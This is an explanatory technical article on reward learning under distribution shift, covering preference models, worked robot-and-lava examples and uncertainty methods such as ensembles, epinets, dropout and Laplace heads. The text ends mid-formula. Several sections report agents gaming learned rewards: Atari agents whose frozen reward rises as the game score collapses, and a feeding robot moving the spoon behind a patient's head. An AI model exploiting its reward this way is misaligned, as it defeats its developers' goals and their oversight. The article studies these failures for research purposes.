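# Uncertainty estimates and inductive bias in reward learning under distribution shift

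## Why does a learned reward function fail on states unlike its training data?

Reward learning is a group of machine-learning methods that infer an artificial agent's goal from human judgements, so that nobody has to write the goal as a formula. The agent might be a robot arm, a chatbot or a program that plays a video game. Its situation at one moment is the *state*. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text it has produced so far. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and shifts its policy towards actions that bring a higher total reward. In games, this number is the score. Most tasks that people care about have no score, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict how a person would judge a state, a whole course of action (a *trajectory*) or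 a written response, and the agent then optimises that prediction.

A reward model learns from a limited set of examples, and the agent usually encounters states outside that set. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda written mostly at the AI company DeepMind, Leike, Krueger and colleagues listed this among the main obstacles to reward modeling and admitted that they saw no principled solution. Two of the ten approaches they discussed are partial remedies. One is a reward model that outputs an estimate of its own uncertainty, and the other is to build in assumptions that make the model extrapolate correctly.

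### Learning from comparisons

The usual judgement is a pairwise comparison. A person sees two short clips of behaviour, or two answers to the same prompt, and picks the better one. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, turned such picks into a reward function with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. It assumes that the probability of preferring a clip grows exponentially with the clip's total reward. For two clips σ¹ and σ² and a learned reward r̂,

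$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_{s\in\sigma^1}\hat r(s)\big)}{\exp\big(\sum_{s\in\sigma^1}\hat r(s)\big)+\exp\big(\sum_{s\in\sigma^2}\hat r(s)\big)}.$$

Only the difference between the two totals matters. Equal totals give 50 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. Training adjusts r̂ to minimise the cross-entropy loss

$$-\sum \big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big],$$

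where the sum runs over all labelled pairs, p is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip, and the label y is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 for the second and 0.5 for a tie. Every term concerns a pair that somebody judged. The loss has nothing to say about a state that occurs in no pair.

### A robot and lava

Suppose a robot crosses rough ground, and its reward is a weighted sum of two features: metres of progress and the number of steps during which it touches lava. People compare walks on ground without lava, so the lava count is always zero and the lava weight has no effect on the reward of any walk they compare. Suppose also that there are two reward functions, lava-averse and lava-blind, which both give progress a weight of 1 but give lava weights of −10 and 0 respectively.

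| Walk | Progress | Steps in lava | Total, lava-averse | Total, lava-blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training ground, longer walk | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Training ground, shorter walk | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| New ground, shortcut through lava | 5 | 2 | −15 | 5 |
| New ground, detour | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The lava-blind and lava-averse reward functions make identical predictions on the lava-free training ground. Each gives the person an 88 percent chance of choosing the longer walk, and each incurs the same loss (0.127) when the person does. On the new ground, the lava-blind function gives the shortcut a 73 percent chance of being chosen, while the lava-averse function gives it about one chance in 180 million. A robot that maximises reward would walk through the lava under the lava-blind function and around it under the lava-averse one. A lava weight of +3 would have fitted the training data just as well,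 and a million more comparisons on lava-free ground could not distinguish between any of these functions.

In practice, the training procedure determines the lava weight. The gradient of the loss with respect to this weight contains the difference in lava steps as a factor, and that difference is always zero in the training data, so the gradient is zero too. The weight therefore stays at its initial value, or shrinks to zero if the procedure penalises large weights (one form of *regularisation*). A standard learner would therefore tend to ignore lava, even though the training data give no evidence for doing so. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one function over others that fit the training data equally well. It can come from a network's architecture, from earlier training on other data, or, as here, from regularisation.

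The example also shows two kinds of uncertainty. Not knowing the lava weight is *epistemic* uncertainty, which is doubt about which reward function is right. Suitable data would reduce it, in this case a few comparisons that include lava. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness or disagreement in the judgements themselves. If people pick the shorter walk 12 times in 100, more comparisons of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of that rate but would not change it.

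*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, when a calibrated model assigns 88 percent probability to its predictions, they are right 88 percent of the time. If people do prefer the longer walk 88 times in 100, both reward functions are perfectly calibrated on the training ground, but at most one can be calibrated near lava. Calibration is therefore always relative to a set of inputs, which is easy to forget when a paper reports a single figure for it.

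Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) formalise this problem in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would generate with unlimited samples, and let g(R) be what the user wants to compute from R, such as the best policy. The data are sufficient if every candidate R′ that generates the same data as the true reward function R*, so that f(R′) = f(R*), also gives the same result, g(R′) = g(R*). Ambiguity is harmless on lava-free ground, for example, because two reward functions that differ only on lava recommend the same path there. It causes errors when g depends on something the data don't cover, such as the reward for stepping on lava.

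### Where the shift comes from

*State distribution shift* is a difference between the states in a reward model's training data and the states it later scores. For a language model, a state is a prompt and a response. States unlike the training data are *out-of-distribution*.

Optimisation can cause this shift even if nothing outside the agent changes. As the agent improves, it reaches states that its earlier versions never reached. For example, if the robot's training ground had lava in a far corner, a robot that walked better would eventually get there. Optimisation also favours states whose reward the model overestimates.

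A changed environment can also cause this failure. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of *CoinRun*, a video game in which the coin is always to the right during training, so an agent can mistake the goal "get the coin" for "run to the right". Both goals fit every training level. In *CoinRun* the game itself provides the reward and the mistake is in the policy, but a reward model trained on clips of those levels would also lack the evidence to tell the two goals apart. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows a similar problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. For every true reward function, there is another that is indistinguishable from it in the training environment but can take any value for state-action pairs at which the new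 environment behaves differently.

For language models, new prompts and new users are a third source of distribution shift. People ask about subjects and write in languages and styles that are missing from the comparison data. New users may also want something different from what the original judges wanted. The right reward function has then changed, and even perfect extrapolation from the old judgements would not recover it.

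### Frozen reward models

The best-known demonstration of the first kind of shift comes from Atari games. Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine of them without access to the game score. Their reward model was a convolutional network, a type designed for images, that predicted reward from the screen. It learned from up to 6,800 labels per run, each comparing two clips of 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds of play. In most runs, the labels came from a program that used the true game score instead of from a human. The agent and reward model trained at the same time, so when the agent's play changed, the judge received clips of the new play.

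Then the researchers took the reward model from the best run on each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps. In no game was the new agent significantly better than the agents trained alongside the reward model, even though its reward model was already fully trained. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, it was much worse. The learned reward rose throughout training while the game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues reprinted one of these training curves as their example of an agent gaming its reward model.

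The same loopholes appeared during joint training, but the judge soon saw clips of the exploit and marked them down. Exploitation persisted only with frozen feedback. The published curves show a single run for each of the three games, and there was no collapse in six other games, so the experiment establishes that the failure happens but gives little evidence of how often to expect it.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) looked for conditions that make this failure worse. Using HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they varied how long the original agent trained during reward learning, from 1 million to 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Longer training produced a better original agent but a worse new agent when they froze the learned reward and trained from scratch. They hypothesize that a well-trained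 agent supplies clips almost entirely of good running, so the reward model gets little data on the transition from bad running to good, which is where a new agent starts. The pattern did not recur in their small gridworlds, but one of those showed the mechanism clearly. Agents earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms, and because the original agents stayed there, the data barely covered the outer room. The network assigned spuriously high rewards to some states in the outer room, and a good share of the new agents went to those states and earned almost no true reward.

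A learned reward function can predict held-out comparisons accurately and still produce policies that fail. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 synthetic comparisons in each of three simulated robot tasks. Accuracy on unseen comparisons from the same distribution was 96.6 percent for reaching a target, 97.6 percent for feeding a patient and 92.8 percent for scratching an itch. Policies optimised on these rewards succeeded in 10, 60 and 1 percent of attempts respectively, compared with 83, 99 and 97 percent for policies trained on the true reward. The failing policies scored higher on the learned rewards than the good ones did, so poor reinforcement learning was not the cause.

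In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all training trajectories. The reward model learned to use the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance, and the two are correlated in front of the face. The robot optimised for this reward carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. This is the same failure as in the lava example, but in a real network that scored well on held-out test data.

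### Shifted prompts and shifted responses

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement of how distribution shift affects reward models for language models. They tested one reward model, built on the language model DeBERTa, on English texts with pairs of summaries that people had compared. To create a shift, they machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the human-preferred response gets the higher score. The reward model's confidence in a pair is the larger of its two Bradley-Terry probabilities. Expected calibration error sorts the pairs into ten bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin.

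| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by two points and did not harm calibration, while translating the responses lowered accuracy by more than six points and made the model clearly overconfident. A plausible reason is that the two responses being compared share a prompt, so an odd prompt shifts both scores together and much of its effect cancels.

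LeVine and colleagues also scrambled the texts by inserting, deleting and replacing words at increasing rates. When the responses were mildly scrambled, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so calibration got worse. With heavy scrambling, confidence fell to match accuracy, and calibration became better than on clean English. But good calibration does not make a model useful. A model that assigns 50 percent to every pair and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its output gives no information about which response is better. The dangerous inputs in this experiment were the moderately unfamiliar ones, because the model was wrong more often on them without a matching drop in confidence.

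This study tested one reward model on one summarisation dataset with an artificial kind of shift, and its authors doubt whether the human labels still apply to heavily scrambled text. Later work has also found a loss of accuracy. *reWordBench* (2025) applied 28 transformations, such as paraphrases, to a standard test set for reward models. Accuracy dropped substantially in both small and large models, and both in models that output a score and in models that write out a judgement. Of seven score-type models, the one that was most accurate on the original test was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 transformations. The effect also depends on the kind of shift. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compared two designs and found that the one that did worse when the wording changed did as well as the other, or better, when the subject changed.

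Optimisation does not always damage a reward's calibration. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a language model as a judge that stated the probability that an answer was correct. The researchers calibrated these probabilities on other models' answers, then trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, against them for 100 steps. The probabilities stayed close to the truth during training. Across 25,600 answers, the average reward was 4 to 6 percentage points below the true rate of correct answers and never above it. The questions had answer keys and the training was short, so the result may not hold for open-ended human preferences or longer training.

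### What low training error guarantees

These failures raise the theoretical question of how bad the optimised policy can be when the reward model's average error on the training distribution is small.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound one half of the answer. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training in language models.) Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. For a fixed policy, the gap between the value that the reward model assigns to it and its true value is at most

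$$\sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_{\text{policy}}\,\|\,D_{\text{train}})}\;\times\;\text{root-mean-square error on } D_{\text{train}}.$$

The chi-squared term measures how far the policy's prompts and responses have moved from the training data. Suppose 1 percent of the training responses have a peculiar style and the optimised policy always writes in that style. If its responses are otherwise typical of the style, the first factor is 10, so with a training error of 0.05 the bound allows an error of up to 0.5 on the policy's responses, which is half the scale. This factor is at most the product of one term for the change in prompts and one for the change in policy, so moderate shifts in both can make it large. Where the training data have no coverage, as with the lava in the robot example, there is no bound.

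In a summary of their paper *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) measure the *regret* of the policy produced by optimising a learned reward function. Regret is the policy's shortfall in true reward, scaled so that the best possible policy has regret 0 and the worst has regret 1. They call a training distribution *safe* if every reward model with an average error of at most ε on it (as a fraction of the reward range) leads to an optimised policy with regret below a chosen limit L.

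They start with good news. If the training distribution gives every combination of state and action some positive probability, then a small enough ε makes it safe. The trouble is how small. The guarantee needs

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\text{range of } J}{\text{range of } R}\cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a)\cdot L,$$

where γ is the discount on future reward, J the total discounted reward of a policy, and D(s,a) the probability of a state-action pair in the training data. The factors before the minimum come to at most 1/√2. With a million state-action pairs the rarest has a probability of at most one in a million, so a regret limit of 0.1 requires an average error below about 0.00000007. The bound is tight up to a factor of √2, which means that better mathematics will not rescue it.

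If one instead fixes a realistic ε, many training distributions are unsafe. A distribution is unsafe if there is a bad policy, meaning one with regret of at least L, whose states and actions together have a probability below ε in the training data. The proof constructs a reward model that is correct everywhere else but assigns far too much reward to that policy's states and actions. The model's average error stays below ε because those states and actions are rare in the data, but the bad policy is optimal under the model. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies that share no states or actions, no training distribution is safe. For example, with ε at 1 percent and a hundred such policies, the states and actions of at least one policy must make up 1 percent of the data or less.

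Language-model training normally adds a penalty (the Kullback-Leibler, or KL, penalty) for moving away from the original model, the *reference policy*, but this does not remove the problem. Fluri and colleagues show that the result still holds if the reference policy gives every response some probability and if, for every prompt, there is at least one bad response that it is sufficiently unlikely to write. They think real models meet these conditions, since almost every possible response to a prompt has a tiny probability. Their example is a harmful answer in which a cat emoji replaces every space. Hardly any training data look like that, so a reward model could score it highly with almost no increase in its training error.

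The theorems prove that such a reward model exists, but not how likely ordinary training is to find it. The authors note that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and they call their results weak evidence about current alignment methods. I take "weak" to refer only to likelihood. Low training error still doesn't provide the guarantee many people want, so any reliability reward models show in practice must come from something else.

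### The proposal of 2018

The direct response is to collect feedback on the states the agent visits during training, which Leike and colleagues expected to mitigate some of the shift. They also list two approaches for states where data remain sparse. One changes what the agent does in those states, and the other changes which reward function the training procedure picks from the many that fit the data.

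Uncertainty estimates serve the first purpose, and the agenda proposes two uses for them. During training, the system can use them to ask people about the states from which it would learn most, a practice known as *active learning*. After deployment, the agent can use them to recognize when an input does not resemble the training data, and then hand the decision to a human or make a risk-averse choice. The robot with an unknown lava weight could request one comparison that includes lava. Or it could consider the whole range of weights that fit the data, find that the shortcut's value has no lower bound while the detour is worth 4 under all of them, and take the detour.

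Uncertainty estimates help under distribution shift only if three conditions hold, which the literature often conflates. First, the stated probabilities must be calibrated, as they were for both of the robot's reward functions on the training ground. Second, uncertainty must rise where the reward model is wrong, but neither function on its own indicates any uncertainty about lava. Third, acting on the uncertainty must improve behaviour, and a robot that halts at every unfamiliar patch of ground avoids burning but never reaches its destination.

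A reward model can't be trained on all possible outcomes, so it needs an inductive bias that helps it generalise appropriately from the data it has. Leike and colleagues expected that this might require non-standard assumptions. They pointed out that common network designs extrapolate linearly, so the estimated reward tends towards plus or minus infinity for extreme inputs. For the robot, a useful bias would make the lava weight negative by default, and could come from earlier training on data in which hot surfaces damage machines. Unlike caution, a correct bias doesn't make the robot take detours around harmless ground, but a wrong one misleads it with no outward sign.

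The agenda lists both remedies for the same three challenges: the amount of feedback, its distribution, and the gap between what a reward model rewards and what the agent ends up pursuing. It lists neither for reward hacking, the exploitation of loopholes seen with the frozen Atari models. Later researchers have, however, tried uncertainty penalties on that problem.

The paper also said that handling out-of-distribution states reliably would take better uncertainty estimates than deep learning could provide at the time, though well-calibrated models might support cautious decisions. In 2018, *ensembles*, groups of models whose disagreement serves as the uncertainty estimate, were a strong baseline. Bayesian methods, which track many plausible parameter settings at once, could help with calibration but did not guarantee it for deep networks.

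## How can a reward model express how unsure it is?

A reward model trained on comparisons outputs the probability that one answer is preferred to another, but that probability is calculated from one reward function and doesn't show whether that function is right. If two answers receive nearly the same reward, the Bradley-Terry formula gives each about a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and some researchers treat such a small margin as a sign that the model is unsure. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, points out that these measures leave out uncertainty about the true reward.

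*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with a drawing that could be a rabbit or a duck. Suppose a network gives each animal a probability of 50 percent. The uncertainty is aleatoric if people are split over the drawing, and epistemic if everyone sees the same animal but the network has had too little data to learn which. The two cases differ when the network has to predict two people's answers at once. If people are split, the answers match half the time and the first doesn't help predict the second, whereas if everyone sees the same animal, the answers always match.

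A set of plausible reward functions makes the same distinction in numbers. Let p be the probability that one of these functions gives to a person choosing the first answer. The variance of the person's choice Y is then

$$\text{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\text{Var}(p)}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[\,p(1-p)\,]}_{\text{aleatoric}},$$

where the variance and the average on the right run over the set. If every function gives 50 percent, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. If half of them give 0 and half give 100 percent, the values are the other way round. The average prediction is 50 percent in both cases, so a model that outputs only the average can't distinguish them. Osband and colleagues prove that this matters for decisions: a network can have a low loss on single predictions and still lead to actions no better than random guessing.

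Estimating epistemic uncertainty therefore requires more than one reward function, either as an explicit set or as a probability distribution over a model's weights.

### Ensembles

The obvious way to get several reward functions is to train several reward models. Each starts from different random weights or sees the data in a different order, and some researchers also give each one its own resampled copy of the data. At use, all K members score the response y to the prompt x. The mean of their scores serves as the reward and the standard deviation as the uncertainty:

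$$r(x,y)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K r_k(x,y),\qquad u(x,y)=\sqrt{\frac1{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^K\big(r_k(x,y)-r(x,y)\big)^2}.$$

If three members of an ensemble give scores of 2, 3 and 7, the reward is the mean, 4, and the uncertainty is the standard deviation, 2.6. This spread is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, since all members are trained on the same judgements and differ only in what they learned from them.

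A full ensemble of five reward models takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single model, even when all five start from the same pretrained model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) also pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. This let them build *finetune ensembles*, whose members share one pretrained model, and *pretrain ensembles*, whose members each have a separate one. Pretrain ensembles are more diverse, but hardly anyone could afford to pretrain a large language model five times just for its reward model.

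Most researchers therefore share the backbone, the large pretrained network that turns a prompt and response into a vector. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) freezes the backbone and uses an ensemble of small networks, called heads, on top of it. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units. A response passes through the backbone only once, so computing 20 scores takes little more compute than computing one. The drawback is that every head receives the same vector. If the backbone maps a correct answer and a subtly wrong one to almost the same point, each head will give them almost the same reward, and the heads will show almost no disagreement about how the two answers compare.

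Ensembles of low-rank adapters (LoRA) are a compromise between ensembles of full models and ensembles of heads. An adapter leaves a large weight matrix frozen and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, which are trained. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Each adapter changes the model's inner layers, so members can differ in how they represent a response as well as in how they score it. Adapters take little storage, but each needs its own pass through the backbone. *RewardUQ* trained eight adapters per ensemble, but only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute required, while it tested heads on models of up to 32 billion.

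None of these designs guarantees disagreement where data are missing. For example, five copies of the robot's linear reward function, trained on lava-free ground, could start with lava weights of −1.2, −0.3, 0.1, 0.6 and 1.3. The usual penalty on large weights would shrink all five to zero. Every copy would then assign the shortcut through two steps of lava a value of 5, and the ensemble's uncertainty would be 0. Resampling the data wouldn't help, because no resample contains lava either.

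The remedy is to pull each member towards its own starting weights instead of towards zero. The five lava weights then stay where they began, the shortcut's rewards range from 2.6 to 7.6, and the uncertainty is 1.9. *RewardUQ* trains its heads this way, with the loss

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\Big[\,\text{cross-entropy}_k+\frac{\lambda}{d}\,\big\|\theta_k-\theta_k^{\text{init}}\big\|^2+\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\big(r_k(x,y^+)+r_k(x,y^-)\big)^2\Big],$$

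where θₖ are the d weights of head k, n is the number of training pairs, and y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected responses. The λ term is the pull towards the starting weights. The γ term deals with an unrelated problem.

### Offsets that look like disagreement

Suppose one ensemble member gives two answers rewards of 2 and 1, and another gives them 12 and 11. Both predict a 73 percent chance that a person prefers the first answer, yet the standard deviation of their rewards is 7.1 for each answer.

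Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so adding any constant C(x) to the rewards of all responses to a prompt x does not change the training loss. Ensemble members can therefore learn different constants for the same prompt. When they do, the minimum or median of their scores is meaningless, and the standard deviation mostly measures how much the constants differ. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes ensemble heads drifting apart in the same way.

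Eisenstein and colleagues solve this with the γ term, which penalises the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair. In the example, the squared sum is 9 for one member and 529 for the other. Shifting both members' rewards to 0.5 and −0.5 reduces it to zero and removes the false disagreement without changing their predictions. Reward models trained on ratings of single responses don't need this correction, because ratings determine the level of the rewards as well as the difference between them.

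*RewardUQ* calls centring crucial and often overlooked, but its search for the best settings of the 20-head ensemble yielded γ = 0 for three of ten base models. Perhaps the heads don't always drift far in a single pass over the data. Centring also acts only on training pairs, so the members' offsets may differ again on an unfamiliar prompt.

Disagreement is safer to measure on a pair of responses than on a single one, because any offset common to both cancels. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) does this by drawing many reward functions from a network. Each function predicts the probability that a person prefers one response to the other, and the variance of these probabilities measures the uncertainty. This works well for choosing which pairs to show people. But reinforcement learning usually needs a reward for a single response, where the offset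 remains a problem.

### Random priors and epistemic networks

When training pulls weights towards their starting values, those values represent a possible prior belief and also affect how well training works. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) separates these two roles. Each ensemble member predicts f + p, where f is a trainable network and p is a second network with random weights that never change. The procedure perturbs the training data slightly for each member, by adding noise or resampling, and then trains f so that f + p fits the perturbed data.

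During training, f learns to cancel the arbitrary values of p on inputs like the training data, so the members' predictions agree there. It isn't trained to cancel p on unfamiliar inputs, so each member's prediction keeps some of its own random function. In the robot example, each p would include a random lava weight, and f would not learn to cancel it by training on lava-free ground.

For linear regression with Gaussian noise, the 2018 paper proves that every member trained this way is an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the data. This requires the random functions and the added noise to come from the distributions the Bayesian model assumes. The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, or to comparisons, which aren't numerical targets with Gaussian noise. In those cases, the spread depends on how large the designer makes p and on whether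 f happens to cancel p where it has no data.

An ensemble of 20 members contains 20 reward functions and no more. An *epistemic neural network* takes an additional random input, the *index*, and each value of the index selects a different function. Ordinary ensembles are a special case in which the index is the number of the member. Osband, Wen and colleagues designed a compact version, the *epinet*, which adds a small network to an existing large one:

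$$f(x,\xi)=\underbrace{\mu(x)}_{\text{base network}}+\underbrace{\sigma^{L}(\phi(x),\xi)}_{\text{trainable}}+\underbrace{\sigma^{P}(\phi(x),\xi)}_{\text{fixed and random}}.$$

Here φ(x) are features from inside the base network, and ξ is the index, a vector drawn from a standard Gaussian. The trainable part starts near zero, so at first nearly all variation with ξ comes from the fixed random part, which plays the same role as p above. Training makes the sum fit the data for every likely ξ. At prediction time, the base network runs once and the small networks run for many values of ξ. The variance of the results is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. On the image dataset ImageNet, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions of several labels than an ensemble of 100 networks, and it had fewer parameters than two of those networks.

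Dwaracherla and colleagues added this kind of head to Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, and kept the language model's original weights fixed. They replaced the separate random network with a training loss that pulls the head's weights towards their starting values. Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses 100 pairs of fixed and trainable networks, which are a small addition to a nine-billion-parameter model. Like every method built on a frozen backbone, these heads can express uncertainty only about features that the backbone represents.

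### Monte Carlo dropout

*Dropout* is a training technique that sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each step, so that the network doesn't learn to depend on any one of them. Developers normally switch it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. It scores the same response several times, each with a different random choice of values to zero (a mask), and takes the mean and standard deviation of the scores. This requires only one trained model. *RewardUQ* tests Monte Carlo dropout with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model itself on comparisons and derives a response's reward from how much more probable the response has become. The 20 masks are applied just before the last layer, so the earlier layers run only once.

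Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer dispute the common interpretation of the spread of scores as an approximate Bayesian posterior. They prove that duplicating the whole dataset doesn't change the distribution of a dropout network's predictions, because the designer sets the dropout rate in advance, whereas epistemic uncertainty should shrink as evidence accumulates. They admit that the case is somewhat contrived, and later variants of dropout tune the rate to the data.

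Dropout can estimate uncertainty badly in a very small model like the robot's. Suppose the learned weights are 1 for progress and 0 for lava, and dropout removes each feature 10 percent of the time and scales it up otherwise to keep the average the same. The standard deviation is then a third of the progress term: 1.3 for the four-metre detour and 1.7 for the five-metre shortcut. These values would be the same whether the weights came from 99 comparisons or 99 million. The two steps of lava add nothing, because removing a feature with zero weight has no effect. Dropout may do better in a deep network, where many features overlap, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

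### The Laplace approximation and the Bayesian linear head

The Laplace approximation calculates a spread from a single trained model, without random masks or extra members. Training ends at the weights with the lowest regularised loss. The data determine a weight well if changing it would raise the loss steeply, and poorly if changing it would hardly affect the loss. The approximation represents the plausible weights as a Gaussian centred on the trained ones, whose covariance is the inverse of H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

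For a model with a billion weights, H would have 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers apply the method to a small part of the model. The simplest choice is a single linear layer on a frozen backbone. The reward is r = θᵀz, where z is the backbone's vector for a response and θ the weights of the head. Training adds a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of θ, which corresponds to a prior belief that each weight lies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√λ. Then

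$$H=\lambda I+\sum_{\text{pairs}} w\,(z^+-z^-)(z^+-z^-)^\top,\qquad u=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z},$$

where I is the identity matrix. Each comparison adds the outer product of the difference between its two vectors, and so reduces uncertainty in the direction in which the two responses differed. The factor w is p(1 − p), with p the predicted preference, so it is largest for close pairs but never above 0.25. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving w out, since it would otherwise have to recompute the whole sum whenever θ changed. Without w, the matrix depends only on which pairs people compared and not on what they answered.

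For the robot, z has two entries, progress and steps in lava. Let λ be 1, and let people compare 99 pairs of walks that differ by one metre of progress and not at all in lava. Leaving out w,

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+99\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.01&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The uncertainty is √0.01 = 0.1 for a metre of progress and √1 = 1 for a step in lava. The detour covers four metres with no lava, so its uncertainty is 0.4. The shortcut covers five metres with two steps in lava, so its uncertainty is √(0.25 + 4) ≈ 2.06.

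The same formula works for the difference between two walks if z is the difference between their vectors. The table assumes a learned progress weight of 1 and a lava weight of 0.

| Comparison | Margin | Predicted preference for the first walk | Uncertainty about the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m against 3 m, no lava | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 m against 1 m, no lava | 2 | 88% | 0.2 |
| 5 m with 2 steps in lava against 4 m without | 1 | 73% | 2.0 |
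| 5 m with 2 steps in lava against 1 m without | 4 | 98% | 2.0 |

Margin and epistemic uncertainty are different quantities in this example. The head assigns a 50 percent probability to either of two identical walks being preferred, and more labels would not improve that prediction. It also assigns a 98 percent probability to people preferring a five-metre walk through lava to a one-metre walk without, although it has no evidence about lava. Someone looking for near-ties would therefore collect more labels on the identical walks and none on the lava comparison.

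The calculation shows that the head's uncertainty can reveal a gap in its data, but not whether lava is good or bad. The uncertainty is also an unreliable measure of how large the error could be, because the value of 1 for lava comes entirely from the regularisation. With λ = 0.01, the uncertainty about lava would be 10, while the uncertainty about progress would still be about 0.1. If the true lava weight is −10, as in the lava-averse function, then with λ = 1 it lies ten standard deviations from the learned weight, and the head assigns almost no probability to the correct reward function.

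The simplified formula also makes the head look more than twice as sure about progress, the familiar direction, as the data justify. At a margin of 1, the omitted factor w is about 0.2, and including it would raise the uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.22.

These scales matter once somebody acts on them. *RewardUQ* forms intervals r ± βu and sets β to 0.5 for the Bayesian linear head and 2 for the 20-head ensemble. With β = 0.5, the lower end of the interval is 3.97 for the shortcut and 3.8 for the detour, so a robot that maximised this cautious estimate would still walk through the lava. It would take the detour only if β were above about 0.6.

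The uncertainty of a preference also depends on how the two responses are compared. *RewardUQ* computes a range for each preference from the upper end of one response's interval and the lower end of the other's. Suppose two walks of five and four metres both include two steps in lava. Each has an uncertainty of about 2, so with β = 0.5 the range for the preference runs from 26 to 95 percent. Applying the formula directly to their difference gives 72 to 74 percent, because the unknown lava term is the same for both and cancels. The wider range is cautious, but it makes the choice look uncertain when the data are enough to settle it.

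All of this assumes that lava is one of the features in z. If the backbone recorded only progress, the shortcut's uncertainty would be 0.5, about the same as that of any other five-metre walk. The Laplace approximation can also cover weights deeper in the network if it is applied to LoRA adapters, as *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) does for reward models. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) gives the variance of a prediction as JΣJᵀ, where Σ is the approximate covariance of the adapter weights and J is the gradient of the prediction with respect to them. This is the linear-head formula with J in place of z. The exact curvature is impractical to compute even for adapters. According to *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the method instead uses an estimate called the Fisher information, computed separately for each layer, which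 ignores how weights in different layers depend on each other.

The Laplace method adds uncertainty after training. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) instead make the adapter weights random and learn their distribution during training, which takes about 1.2 times as much compute as training an ordinary adapter. Each draw of the weights gives a different model, and the spread of their predictions expresses epistemic uncertainty. They tested the method on reasoning and language modelling, so how well it works for reward models is still unknown.

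### Heads that predict a spread

A head can also output its uncertainty directly, in a single pass and with almost no extra compute. A head trained this way learns to predict the spread of the judgements, which is aleatoric uncertainty.

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, train such a head on numerical ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. For each attribute it outputs a mean μ and the logarithm of a standard deviation s. With maximum-likelihood training, the loss for a rating R is, apart from a constant,

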